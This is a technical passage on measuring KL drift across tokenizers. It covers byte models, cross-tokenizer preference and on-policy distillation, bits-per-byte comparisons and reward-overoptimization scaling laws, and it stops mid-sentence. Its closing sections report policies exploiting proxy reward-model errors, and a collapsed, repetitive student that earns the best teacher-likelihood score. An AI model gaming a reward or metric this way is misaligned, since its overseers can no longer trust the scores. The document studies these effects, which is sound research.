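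A string-level penalty does not discourage drift in segmentation. In the toy example the penalty is zero, so the policy would keep writing `a|b` half the time. Readers can't see this, but unusual segmentations make responses longer in tokens and can affect the predictions that follow. When the reward depends only on the string, both penalties also have the same best distribution over text. The main argument for the string-level version is therefore that it measures drift in the text alone, which makes it more useful for checking a run than for training one. A few hundred responses per checkpoint might be enough for such a check.

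None of the three conversion papers trains a policy with this penalty. Vieira and colleagues suggest using their method to enforce character-level constraints and to predict human reading times. The other two papers test code completion and combinations of models.

In one experiment, Hayase and colleagues used byte-level log-ratios between a trained model and its starting point. They subtracted the next-byte scores of a base OLMo 2 model from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer. Llama's accuracy on school math problems rose from 55% to 77%. They used the log-ratio to guide generation and did not train Llama or penalize drift.

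### Models that write bytes

Another way to avoid the sum over segmentations is to train a model whose tokens are single bytes. Each string then has only one token sequence, so the segmentation term is zero and the token-level KL equals the string-level KL.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a byte model. Of the 248,320 entries in its vocabulary, they kept only the 256 single bytes and 128 special or reserved entries. They left the rest of the network unchanged and continued training on 4.77 billion bytes of text, which took 179 hours on eight GPUs.

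The byte model was about as good as the original on several tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. It lost 4 to 5 points on a Chinese exam but gained 9 points on a test of spelling and editing English text. However, it generates about four times as many tokens for the same text. On the same GPU, it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original model's speed. This is a serious drawback for PPO and GRPO, which generate new responses throughout training.

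UTF-8 creates a small exception to the rule of one sequence per string. Some byte sequences are not valid text, and software often displays any invalid byte as the same replacement symbol, so two different outputs can look identical to a reader. Zhang and colleagues prevent invalid sequences by blocking the bytes that would cause them. A trainer that used such a filter while sampling would also have to apply it when computing probabilities, as with top-p sampling.

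Converting to single bytes also doesn't remove the other effects of splitting text. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo* that byte models still have a tokenizer, UTF-8. Clipping and the k2 or k3 estimate for a response still depend on the text being split into bytes. With a clipping limit of 1.2, if the probability of each letter in a five-letter word rises by the same factor, the word can become about 2.5 times as probable before any letter reaches the limit. However, the average KL per token becomes an average per byte, which has the same meaning for every model that uses UTF-8.

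### Preference training on a byte model

Zhang and colleagues also applied preference training to their model, because 46% of its answers contained repeated passages. They sampled 61,600 responses and paired clean ones with repetitive ones. They then trained on these pairs with length-normalized DPO, adding a target margin as in SimPO and a small term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred response.

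Since each token is a byte, this loss divides the log-ratio by the number of bytes. The byte model's β of 2 is therefore not comparable with the β of 5 in Tulu 3, where the loss divides by the number of tokens. Qwen's original tokenizer averages 3.84 bytes per token on Chinese Wikipedia, so for such text, dividing by bytes with β = 2 has the same effect as dividing by tokens with β = 0.52.

The results were mixed:

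- DPO alone reduced the share of bad responses from 11.9% to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 school math problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average answer became three times as long.
- In the second round, they first fine-tuned the model on its own clean responses, choosing the shortest correct ones for logic problems. With DPO after that, accuracy was 92.7%.
- A third round reduced bad responses to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. Zhang and colleagues blame their habit of choosing the shortest response as the preferred one.

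These problems seem to come from the choice of pairs rather than the use of bytes. The preferred responses had a median length of 634 bytes and the rejected ones 4,918, so dividing by bytes gives the log-ratio of a typical preferred response nearly eight times the weight of that of a typical rejected one. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same training on the original token model, so we can't tell from their experiment whether bytes made preference training better or worse. They deleted the weights from these runs and kept only the logs.

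### Patches and end-of-token symbols

Many byte models save computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large network runs once per patch, and another small network predicts the next bytes. Whether segmentation affects the KL again depends on how the model sets the patch boundaries.

In most earlier designs, a boundary depends only on the bytes so far, so a given model always splits the same text into the same patches. The policy and the reference model could learn to split it differently, but each would still assign a single probability to each byte sequence. The KL over bytes would therefore still be the string-level KL, with no segmentation term.

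Minixhofer and colleagues wanted Bolmo, a byte model made from Olmo 3, to use patches that resemble the old tokens. Where a token ends depends on the text that follows. In "flowerbed", a sensible first patch is "flower", but those six letters alone don't determine whether the next one will be "b" or "s". Bolmo therefore uses the next byte to place patch boundaries in existing text. During generation, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so Bolmo predicts each boundary together with the byte before it. Its output vocabulary has 512 symbols, two for each byte value, one of which also marks the end of a patch.

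The same string can therefore come from many different output sequences. If the policy and the reference model disagree about where to end patches, a KL over these 512 symbols includes a segmentation term, just as it does with tokens. Adding the two probabilities for each byte would not fully remove that term, because later predictions still depend on earlier boundaries.

Retokenization can also return. If a trainer keeps only the text of a response, Bolmo will place the boundaries again by looking ahead, and they may differ from the ones it generated. Minixhofer and colleagues describe the arrangement as "precisely equivalent to what happens in subword-level LLMs". To avoid a mismatch, a trainer would have to save the boundaries as well as the bytes.

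A similar choice arises when a byte model learns from a token model. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained byte models with about 1.3 billion parameters to imitate Llama 3 8B. They needed to convert Llama's token probabilities into byte probabilities without running Llama again for every byte.

In their example, the model has written "Tiram" and gives the next token `isu` a probability of 0.5, and `isk` and `is` 0.125 each. Suppose the next two bytes are "i" and "s". The byte after them could be "u" or "k", but if the token was `is`, it depends on a token that the model hasn't predicted yet. Marathe and colleagues tried two solutions:

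- The approximate method ignores `is` and rescales the rest, which gives "u" 80% and "k" 20%.
- The exact method adds a symbol for the end of a token. It gives "u" 66.7%, "k" 16.7% and the end symbol 16.7%.

The approximate method produces an ordinary byte model, with one sequence for each string. The exact method preserves the larger model's probabilities but also its token boundaries, so a string again has as many sequences as it has segmentations. If we converted both a policy and its reference model with the exact method, the KL between the converted models would equal the original token-level KL, including the segmentation term.

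The end symbols also increase the computation needed for the same text by about 31%. Marathe and colleagues still favour the exact method, because they predict that with enough training it will score up to 1.9% higher on standard tests than the approximate one. They compare the models on language modelling and standard tests, without a preference-training stage. The approximate method has an advantage for a KL penalty, because its byte sequences contain no token boundaries on which the policy and the reference model could differ.

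## Training against a model with another tokenizer

A trainer can choose between a token-level and a string-level KL if the policy and the reference model share a tokenizer, but only the string-level KL exists when their tokenizers differ.

### What is undefined and what is not

A token-level KL requires log π_ref(y) for the token sequence y that the policy sampled, but a reference model with another vocabulary may not have those tokens. Token identifiers don't help, because the same number can stand for `ing` in one vocabulary and a Chinese character in another. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) calls them "tokenizer-local coordinates". The next-token distributions don't match either. In an example from *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model outputs 50,000 scores and the other 32,000. The fifth token of a response can also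 begin at a different character in each tokenization. *ACTD* (2026) therefore calls token-level divergence "inapplicable" here and aligns both the sequences and the vocabularies first.

Both models still give every string a probability. Suppose the policy generates "ab" as the single token `ab` half the time and "c" half the time. The reference model has no token `ab`. It generates `c` with probability 0.4 and `a` with probability 0.6, and `b` follows `a` half the time. So it gives "ab" a probability of 0.3, and the string-level KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or 0.37 nats. There is no segmentation term, because the two models have no common set of segmentations to compare.

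A trainer can estimate this KL by scoring each response twice, once in the policy's sampled tokens y and once in the reference model's canonical tokenization c_ref(s) of the same text. On average, the difference is

E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(c_ref(s)) ] = string-level KL − E[ log q_ref(s) ] − E[ H(π(· | s)) ]

where q_ref(s) is again the reference model's canonical share, and H is the entropy of the policy's segmentations. If both models write only canonical tokens, both extra terms are zero. If only the policy does, the estimate is too high by the kind of gap that Chirkova and colleagues measured on existing text.

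The total for a whole response is fairly easy to estimate, but dividing it among positions is hard. Trainers want to divide it because a signal at every token is less noisy than one number per response. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives an exact procedure for scoring a sequence under a vocabulary that isn't the model's own, and a faster approximation for large vocabularies. Most other methods use an approximate alignment.

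### A reference or a teacher

Nearly all of this work is about distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them. The usual loss is KL(π || π_T), which is the RLHF penalty with the teacher π_T in place of the reference model.

The formula is the same, but its purpose is different. A reference model is usually the policy's own starting point, so the penalty starts at zero and limits how far a reward can move the policy. A teacher is somewhere else, and the loss moves the policy towards it. If π_0 is the student before training, then

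−KL(π || π_T) = E[ log π_T(s) − log π_0(s) ] − KL(π || π_0)

Distillation is therefore KL-penalized training with β = 1, where the reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the starting student's. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also mention this connection in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*.

If a penalty towards a reference model is wrong at a few positions, the reward can still guide the policy, but pure distillation has no other training signal, so the student learns the errors.

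### A DPO reference with another tokenizer

Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, introduce cross-tokenizer preference distillation, which trains a student on preference pairs with a loss like DPO's. A larger model from another family serves as both teacher and reference. They used Qwen2.5 14B as the reference for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 1B.

The method first encodes each response with both tokenizers and finds the character positions where both tokenizations have a boundary. The text between two such positions is an aligned span. For example, if the student splits "unbelievable" into `un|bel|iev|able` and the teacher splits it into `unb|eliev|able`, both have boundaries after "unbeliev" and at the end, so the aligned spans are "unbeliev" and "able".

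The log-ratio of a span is the sum of the student's log-probabilities for its tokens in that span minus the sum of the teacher's for its own. If the student gives its three tokens for "unbeliev" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the teacher gives its two tokens 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.1 and 0.05, so the log-ratio is 0.69 nats.

Nguyen and colleagues state the assumption behind this openly: the probability of a span equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That leaves out two things:

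- Each model could also have written the span in other tokens. This is the familiar gap between the canonical tokenization and the string.
- A token can run past the end of the span. If the teacher also has a token `unbelievable`, that token contributes to the probability that "unbeliev" comes next, but the product doesn't include it.

The second omission does not change the plain sum for a complete response, because the span log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the two canonical tokenizations wherever the span boundaries fall.

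But CTPD uses a weighted sum, multiplying each span's log-ratio by a weight, as an earlier method called TIS-DPO does. Nguyen and colleagues compute the weights by training two more copies of the teacher, one with DPO and one with DPO on reversed preferences. For each span in a preferred response, they limit the log-ratio between these copies to the range −0.5 to 1.5, then take its exponential as the weight.

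With these weights, the result depends on where both tokenizers split the text. Suppose two neighbouring pieces of text each have a log-ratio of 1 between the two copies and 0.3 between the student and the reference. As separate spans, each has a weight of 2.72, and together they contribute 1.63. If a token in either model crosses the boundary, they form one span. Its log-ratio between the two copies is 2, which exceeds the limit, so the weight is capped at 4.48 and the contribution is 2.69.

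### What the foreign reference changes

In ordinary DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical at the start, so every pair has the same influence on the first update. With a teacher as the reference, the influence of a pair is proportional to

σ( β · [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] − β · [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] )

This example omits the span weights, uses β = 0.1 as in CTPD, and assumes the student assigns both responses the same probability. If the teacher's log-probability is 10 nats higher for the preferred response, the expression is 0.73. If it is 10 nats higher for the rejected response, the expression is 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the teacher favours the preferred response more strongly than the student does.

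The best policy also becomes the teacher's distribution scaled by the exponential of the reward, so the implicit KL constraint no longer keeps the student near its own starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on about 63,000 preference pairs and report the average score on six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
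| Supervised fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 41.4 |
| DPO | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.2 | 42.6 |
| Best of three earlier cross-tokenizer distillation methods | 64.6 | 41.4 |
| CTPD | 67.4 | 43.3 |

They then changed one part of the method at a time for the 8-billion-parameter student. Using the student as its own reference lowered the average from 67.4 to 65.3, slightly below ordinary DPO, so the teacher's span weights did not help without the teacher as reference. Estimating the weights from two copies of the student gave 65.9, and dividing each weight by the length of its span gave 65.5. Random weights between −1 and 1 gave 54.8, which is unsurprising because a negative weight reverses the preference for that span.

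These results support using a stronger model as the reference. They are weaker evidence about the spans, because no run used an equally strong teacher with the student's own tokenizer. Such a run would show how much is lost by aligning the spans. The tests also don't measure whether people prefer the new answers or how far the student moved from its starting point.

### Translating the teacher's distribution

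A span log-ratio covers only the text that the student wrote. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces byte-prefix marginalization (BPM), which also uses the probabilities of everything the teacher might have written instead. BPM converts the teacher's next-token distribution into a distribution over the student's tokens.

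The rule is to assign each teacher token to the longest student token that its bytes begin with. In Wang and colleagues' example, the student's vocabulary lacks `then` and `they`:

| Teacher's token | Probability | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| `the` | 0.38 | `the` |
| `then` | 0.22 | `the` |
| `they` | 0.12 | `the` |
| `a` | 0.10 | `a` |
| `an` | 0.08 | `an` |
| Tokens that begin with no student token | 0.10 | A residual category |

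The student's target is therefore 0.72 for `the`, 0.10 for `a`, 0.08 for `an` and 0.10 for the residual. The probabilities still add up to one, and each goes to a token that matches the text.

If the student goes on to write "then", its next token `n` starts in the middle of a teacher token. BPM keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with "the" and rescales their probabilities, so the target is 0.22/0.72 = 0.31 for `n`, 0.17 for `y`, and 0.53 for the residual.

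### When the translation is exact

Wang and colleagues prove that the target at a shared boundary is exact if each student token up to the next shared boundary lies within a single teacher token. More than 99% of training positions met this condition, and the figure was 99.5% even for the teacher whose tokenizer differed most from the student's.

The proof also assumes that the student's encoder always takes the longest token that fits. BPE doesn't always do this; GPT-2, for example, encodes `Thing` as `T|hing`. If GPT-2 were the student and the teacher had a token `Thing`, BPM would assign that token's probability to `Th` or a longer token, while the student would normally start with `T`. Wang and colleagues argue that this has little effect, and they found no difference from real tokenizer behaviour in their checks, but they haven't proved a bound on the effect.

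Exactness also holds only for a given teacher tokenization, which depends on the text that follows. Suppose the student has written `the` and then writes a space instead of `n`. The teacher's encoder puts a boundary after `the`, so the next target comes from a distribution that gives `n` almost no probability. The target after `the` therefore depends on which character the student writes next, even though the preceding text is the same. In the example, the teacher continues `the` with `n` or `y` 47% of the time. A student that already matched this rate would get an average target of only about 22% for those letters (0.47 × 0.47), because the target is 47% when it writes one of them and nearly zero otherwise. The effect should be small where one continuation is almost certain.

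Some of the remaining positions, under 1% of the total, are important. In the experiments, the student has a single token that ends its reasoning, while one of the teachers encodes the same marker as three tokens. No single teacher token covers the marker, so the basic rule would give the student's token a target near zero and train the student never to stop reasoning. BPM instead multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the teacher's own tokenization of the marker. If those probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the target is 0.60. This is a lower bound, because the teacher could also produce the marker with other token sequences.

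### Benchmark results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 20,000 mathematics and coding prompts, with three teachers. They compared BPM with three earlier on-policy methods (ULD, GOLD and SimCT) and with fine-tuning on the teacher's own responses. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, three in mathematics and three in coding. The student scored 24.7 before training.

| | Qwen3-32B as teacher | GLM-Z1-9B as teacher | MiniMax-M2.7 as teacher |
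|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 67.4 | 63.0 | 65.4 |
| ULD | 25.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GOLD | 29.7 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| SimCT | 35.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's responses | 33.8 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| BPM, default loss | 35.8 | 38.6 | 33.8 |
| BPM, best of three losses | 39.0 | 41.5 | 38.7 |

The headline margins of 3.7 to 6.6 points come from choosing the best of three divergences for BPM, which was always the forward KL, KL(π_T || π). With the default, a mixture of both directions, the margins were 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points. When Wang and colleagues generated new answers for the MiniMax pair, the default version scored 0.2 points below ULD, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.8. The choice of divergence therefore accounts for a good part of the lead. The reverse KL, the direction that the RLHF penalty uses, did worst with two of the three teachers. With MiniMax, the model trained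 on the reverse KL eventually collapsed into repetition.

Differing token boundaries also can't be the main explanation for the Qwen3-32B result, because 99.65% of the student's positions there matched the teacher's one to one. The methods differ more in how they treat the rest of the vocabulary and the end of a response.

### The whitespace failure

In BPM's first runs, with GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the share of generated programs that passed their tests rose during the first pass over the data but began to fall at step 113 of 156, during the second pass. In samples of 128 programs per checkpoint, this share dropped from 49% to 9%. Math accuracy stayed stable.

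The cause was indentation, which determines the structure of a Python program. At the end of training, 84% of the programs had broken indentation. In one example, the algorithm was correct, but the lines of a single block were indented by five, seven, eight and nine spaces, so the program could not run.

Tokenizers usually have separate tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, and different tokenizers split the same indentation differently. When a teacher gives some probability to a short run, that may only mean the remaining spaces come in the next token. BPM turned that probability into a target for a shorter student token, which trained the student to indent less or differently. At these positions, the target gave the token the student had generated an average probability of 73%, but less than 50% in a quarter of cases. The errors on each line were small but added up over a program.

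The fix was to mask every position where the student's token consists only of spaces or tabs, which removed about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. An otherwise identical run with this mask ended with no broken indentation. Masking the same number of other positions, chosen at random, didn't prevent the decline, so the whitespace positions were responsible.

Two models that share a tokenizer can segment text differently and still produce the same string. Here the translation turned a tendency to segment text a certain way into a different string. ULD, GOLD and SimCT showed no comparable collapse on the same data, presumably because their targets follow the teacher's bytes less closely.

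### A collapsed student with the best score

Wang and colleagues also measured how probable the teacher finds the student's text, in bits per byte. A lower number should mean that the student writes more like the teacher. With the GLM teacher, these were the results on mathematics problems:

| Student | Teacher's bits per byte on student's text | Student's bits per byte on teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
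| Before training | 0.449 | 0.242 |
| SimCT | 0.155 | 0.248 |
| ULD | 0.231 | 0.241 |
| GOLD | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| BPM, default loss | 0.250 | 0.237 |

SimCT has by far the best score in the first column, although its student had collapsed into repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the teacher gives it a high probability.

The string-level KL from student to teacher, per byte, is the teacher's bits per byte on the student's text minus the student's entropy per byte. Subtracting the entropy lowers the KL much more for a varied student than for one that repeats itself, so using the teacher's bits per byte alone rewards repetition.

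The second column reverses the roles and measures how well the student predicts text that the teacher wrote. The student can't improve this score by repeating itself, and SimCT comes last. BPM and GOLD differ by only 0.001 bits per byte, so this column is more useful for detecting a collapse than for ranking students that haven't collapsed.

### Stop tokens

The end-of-response token has no bytes, so aligning text cannot match it between models. It still belongs in the KL, because the probability of a complete response includes the probability of stopping there.

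If a trainer treats the student's stop token as ordinary text, the teacher receives a strange string of characters and gives it almost no probability, so the student learns not to stop. BPM removes stop tokens before aligning the text and assigns the teacher's total probability of stopping to the student's stop token.

A teacher's tokenizer may not declare every token that ends a reply. GLM-Z1-9B's tokenizer declares an end-of-text token, but its chat template ends a reply with the marker that opens the user's next turn. A trainer that relied on the declared token would never receive the teacher's signal to stop, so Wang and colleagues collect stop tokens from the tokenizer, the generation settings and the chat template. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the share of answers on a mathematics contest that hit the length limit fell from 97% to 34% with BPM, and to between 49% and 62% with the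 other methods.

Students don't always benefit from imitating when the teacher stops. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while its students were limited to 32,000 or fewer in training. Training against this teacher made the students less likely to finish, and many responses reached the token limit. *SimpleOPD* therefore masked the tokens that end the reasoning and the response.

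### What other methods discard

The other methods differ mainly in which part of the teacher's information they give up.

ULD sorts both next-token distributions and compares them rank by rank. This doesn't require aligning the vocabularies, but it discards which token each probability belongs to. In the table with `the` and `then`, a student that gave 0.38 to `an` and 0.08 to `the` would match the teacher just as well as one that assigned those probabilities to the correct tokens.

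Other methods compare only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. In the same example, this leaves out 44% of the teacher's probability. According to *CSD* (2026), GOLD uses a KL divergence for the shared tokens and ULD's ranking for the rest. SimCT also compares some short sequences that both tokenizers can express.

Likelihood matching, which CTPD uses, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to an aligned span. The teacher provides only one number per span, so the student learns whether its text was too probable but not what text would have been better.

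Singh and colleagues avoid the student's vocabulary by giving the student a second output layer that predicts bytes. They compute the teacher's byte probabilities with the beam search of Vieira and colleagues, train the new layer to match them, and remove the layer afterwards. Translating the byte probabilities back into the student's vocabulary would require computing 30,000 to 250,000 token probabilities at every position, which they consider too much computation.

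The added layer predicts up to ten bytes of a token at once, without reading the earlier bytes of that token. Suppose the next token is "he" or "it" with equal probability. After "h", the teacher gives "e" a probability of 100%, but the layer has to give "e" and "t" 50% each for the second byte. Even if the student predicted the next token perfectly, the KL at that byte would be 0.69 nats. The teacher's predictions also influence the ordinary output layer only indirectly, through the shared network.

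When Singh and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B the tokenizer of Qwen2, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 60.5 to 58.3, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.3 to 30.6. Two other methods kept the instruction-following score at 58.5 and 62.8.

### Using only identical tokens

The simplest approach is to use the teacher only where a student token and a teacher token cover exactly the same text. *SimpleOPD* (He et al.) does this by setting the teacher's log-probability equal to the student's at all other positions, which makes the log-ratio there zero.

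The remaining sum is no longer a KL divergence. Suppose the student writes "cat" and "axolotl" half the time each, and the teacher writes them 60% and 40% of the time. The true KL is 0.02 nats. If the two tokenizers agree only on "cat", the sum averages 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6), or −0.09 nats. The sum can still push the student in the right direction, but it doesn't measure the student's distance from the teacher.

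*SimpleOPD* also adds an ordinary KL penalty towards the student's own starting point, which causes no difficulty because both models have the same tokenizer. The two terms pull in different directions. If both were exact KL divergences over strings and the penalty had coefficient c, the best policy would be proportional to

π_T(s)^(1/(1+c)) · π_0(s)^(c/(1+c))

With c = 0.5, the teacher's log-probability has two thirds of the weight. With c = 1, the two models count equally.

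Without the KL penalty, responses kept getting longer. With c = 0.5, almost none reached the length limit. On a test of mathematical proofs, the student Intern-S2-Preview scored 21.7 before training, 38.1 with masked stop tokens, 38.5 with the KL penalty, and 44.5 with both, compared with the teacher's 45.0. Another student, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0 on the same test with coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, up from 30.8.

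### Coverage and reliability

Most of a student's tokens can match the teacher's exactly even when their vocabularies differ considerably. In October 2026, Hou and colleagues reported on three teacher–student pairs whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65% (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either vocabulary). Between 86% and 97% of the tokens the students wrote matched a teacher token exactly. The pair with the smallest overlap had the highest match rate, because frequently used tokens tend to be in both vocabularies. At the matched positions, both models gave about 99% or more of their probability to shared tokens.

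Hou and colleagues then tested whether it helps to include the remaining text in the loss. They started from a strict method, which minimizes the KL over common tokens at matched positions, and added a span loss for all other text. The span loss is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities of each span. They tried six weights for it with each of three student-teacher pairs. All 18 runs had lower average accuracy than the strict method, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points.

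| Method | Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.2 3B | Granite 4.1 8B to Phi-4-mini | Granite 4.1 8B to Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.0 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| ULD | 29.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| GOLD | 27.2 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| SimCT | 31.6 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| Strict | 32.9 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| Strict plus span loss (weight 1) | 31.7 | 41.4 | 46.5 |

The gradients may explain this. The gradients of the span loss were nearly unrelated to those of the strict loss, and for one pair the two pointed in partly opposite directions at first. The span loss's gradients also grew relative to the strict loss's during training, from 0.3 to 1.9 times their size for the first pair.

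Hou and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the teacher's signal matters more than how much text it covers. The whitespace failure fits this conclusion, since leaving out a few percent of the positions fixed it. But the experiment tests only one way of covering the remaining text. The squared difference is twice the k2 estimate for the span and is calculated from a single sampled path, while the strict loss averages over all common tokens. The drop in accuracy could come from the noise of using a single path rather than from the spans themselves.

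Part of the strict method's advantage over the older methods, ULD and GOLD, may come from stopping at the right time, because in these experiments only the strict method trains on the end of each response. Hou and colleagues also didn't train a model with BPM. A direct comparison would require training the same student with BPM and with strict matching, using the same divergence and treatment of stop tokens.

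## Comparing drift across models and languages in bits per byte

Drift per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. Compression researchers had the same problem with prediction losses and adopted bits per byte.

### KL as extra bits

A compressor gives shorter codes to more probable texts. Suppose a reference model gives answer A half the time, and answers B and C a quarter of the time each. The best code for these answers uses one bit for A (0) and two bits each for B and C (10 and 11). Suppose a policy instead gives C half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. Its answers take 1.75 bits on average with the reference model's code, but would take 1.5 with the best code for the policy. The extra 0.25 bits are the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

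In general, for a string s that the policy writes,

E[−log₂ π_ref(s)] = H(π) + KL(π || π_ref)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average code length for text sampled from the policy, using a code based on the reference model. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the shortest possible average code length for that text.

A compressed file only has to preserve the text, but if we code token sequences instead of strings, it also records where the tokenizer split that text. The segmentation term is the number of extra bits needed to record the policy's token boundaries when the code was built for the reference model's boundaries.

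### From perplexity to bits per byte

Measuring information per character is older than tokenizers. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1992 researchers at IBM built a model that predicted whole words and their spellings, but they still reported its result as 1.75 bits per character.

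Many later papers used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or token, so their results depend on how the text is divided. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 800 bits, its perplexity is 16 when the tokenizer cuts the text into 200 tokens and 9.2 when it cuts it into 250. The loss is 0.8 bits per byte in both cases.

Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues ran into this in 2018, in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* They compared models of 21 European languages on translations of the same text, and divided every total by the number of characters in the English version. In a 2019 blog post, Mielke gave the general rule for different segmentations: take each model's total log-probability for the same text and divide by the same number. *The Pile* (2020), a large public collection of training text, used bits per UTF-8 byte, partly because Unicode leaves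 it unclear what counts as one character. The conversion is

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats / log 2) × (tokens / bytes)

Bits per byte is now a common way to compare models with different tokenizers. It removes the token count from the denominator, but the numerator is usually still computed from the probability of the canonical tokenization alone.

### Cross-entropy is not drift

Published figures in bits per byte are nearly always cross-entropies, and a low cross-entropy doesn't imply a low KL. Suppose one policy writes varied text with an entropy of 0.50 bits per byte, and the reference model needs 0.56 bits per byte to code it. The KL is 0.06 bits per byte. A second policy repeats itself, so its entropy is only 0.05, and the reference model needs 0.20. The second policy has the lower cross-entropy but a KL of 0.15, more than twice that of the first. (This is how a collapsed student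 could get the best score from its teacher.)

The KL in the penalty is an average over text the policy generates, so subtracting two models' scores on a fixed text doesn't give it. If the reference model needs 0.56 bits per byte for Wikipedia and the policy needs 0.60, the difference of 0.04 measures how much worse the policy has become at predicting Wikipedia.

### Reward against the square root of KL

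The best-known use of KL as a budget is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 models and used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose, then fell as the policies began to exploit the proxies' errors.

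Gao and colleagues plotted this against d, the square root of the total KL in nats. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so the square root is closer to an ordinary distance. They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward fitted these curves:

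- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

These formulas fit equally well in bits or nats, because a constant factor only changes a and b. The same would be true of an average per token if responses always had the same number of tokens. But if the policy's responses get longer during training, dividing by length changes the shape of the curve. Values of a and b fitted with one tokenizer also wouldn't carry over to another.

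Two of their other findings show the limits of a KL budget. First, adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Second, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so they advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL without increasing the reward, and drift in segmentation is one such change.

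*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL.

### How large a budget the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the square root from a simple model in which the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a KL of K nats, a standard inequality limits the gain in average reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives

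gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

So a policy with a KL of 2 nats can gain at most two standard deviations.

The preference data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore only adds the risk of exploiting errors. Increasing pM from 1,000 to a million takes a thousand times more data but only doubles the useful budget, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

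Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. These fits are too close to distinguish, but the experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, and didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning.

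If the reward depends only on the string, the √(2K) limit on reward gain also holds when K is the string-level KL, so any segmentation term uses up KL budget without allowing more reward. The limit also doesn't depend on length. A total of 2 nats allows the same gain whether the responses have 100 bytes or 10,000, so a budget for over-optimization has to be set in total KL rather than KL per byte.

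### Best-of-n as a check

Best-of-n is useful for testing units because we know roughly how large its KL is without computing any token probabilities. Take a response that scores at least as high as a fraction u of the starting model's responses. If every single response is rare, best-of-n makes this one about n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before, so its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. For the winner out of n responses, log u averages −1/n. The KL is therefore

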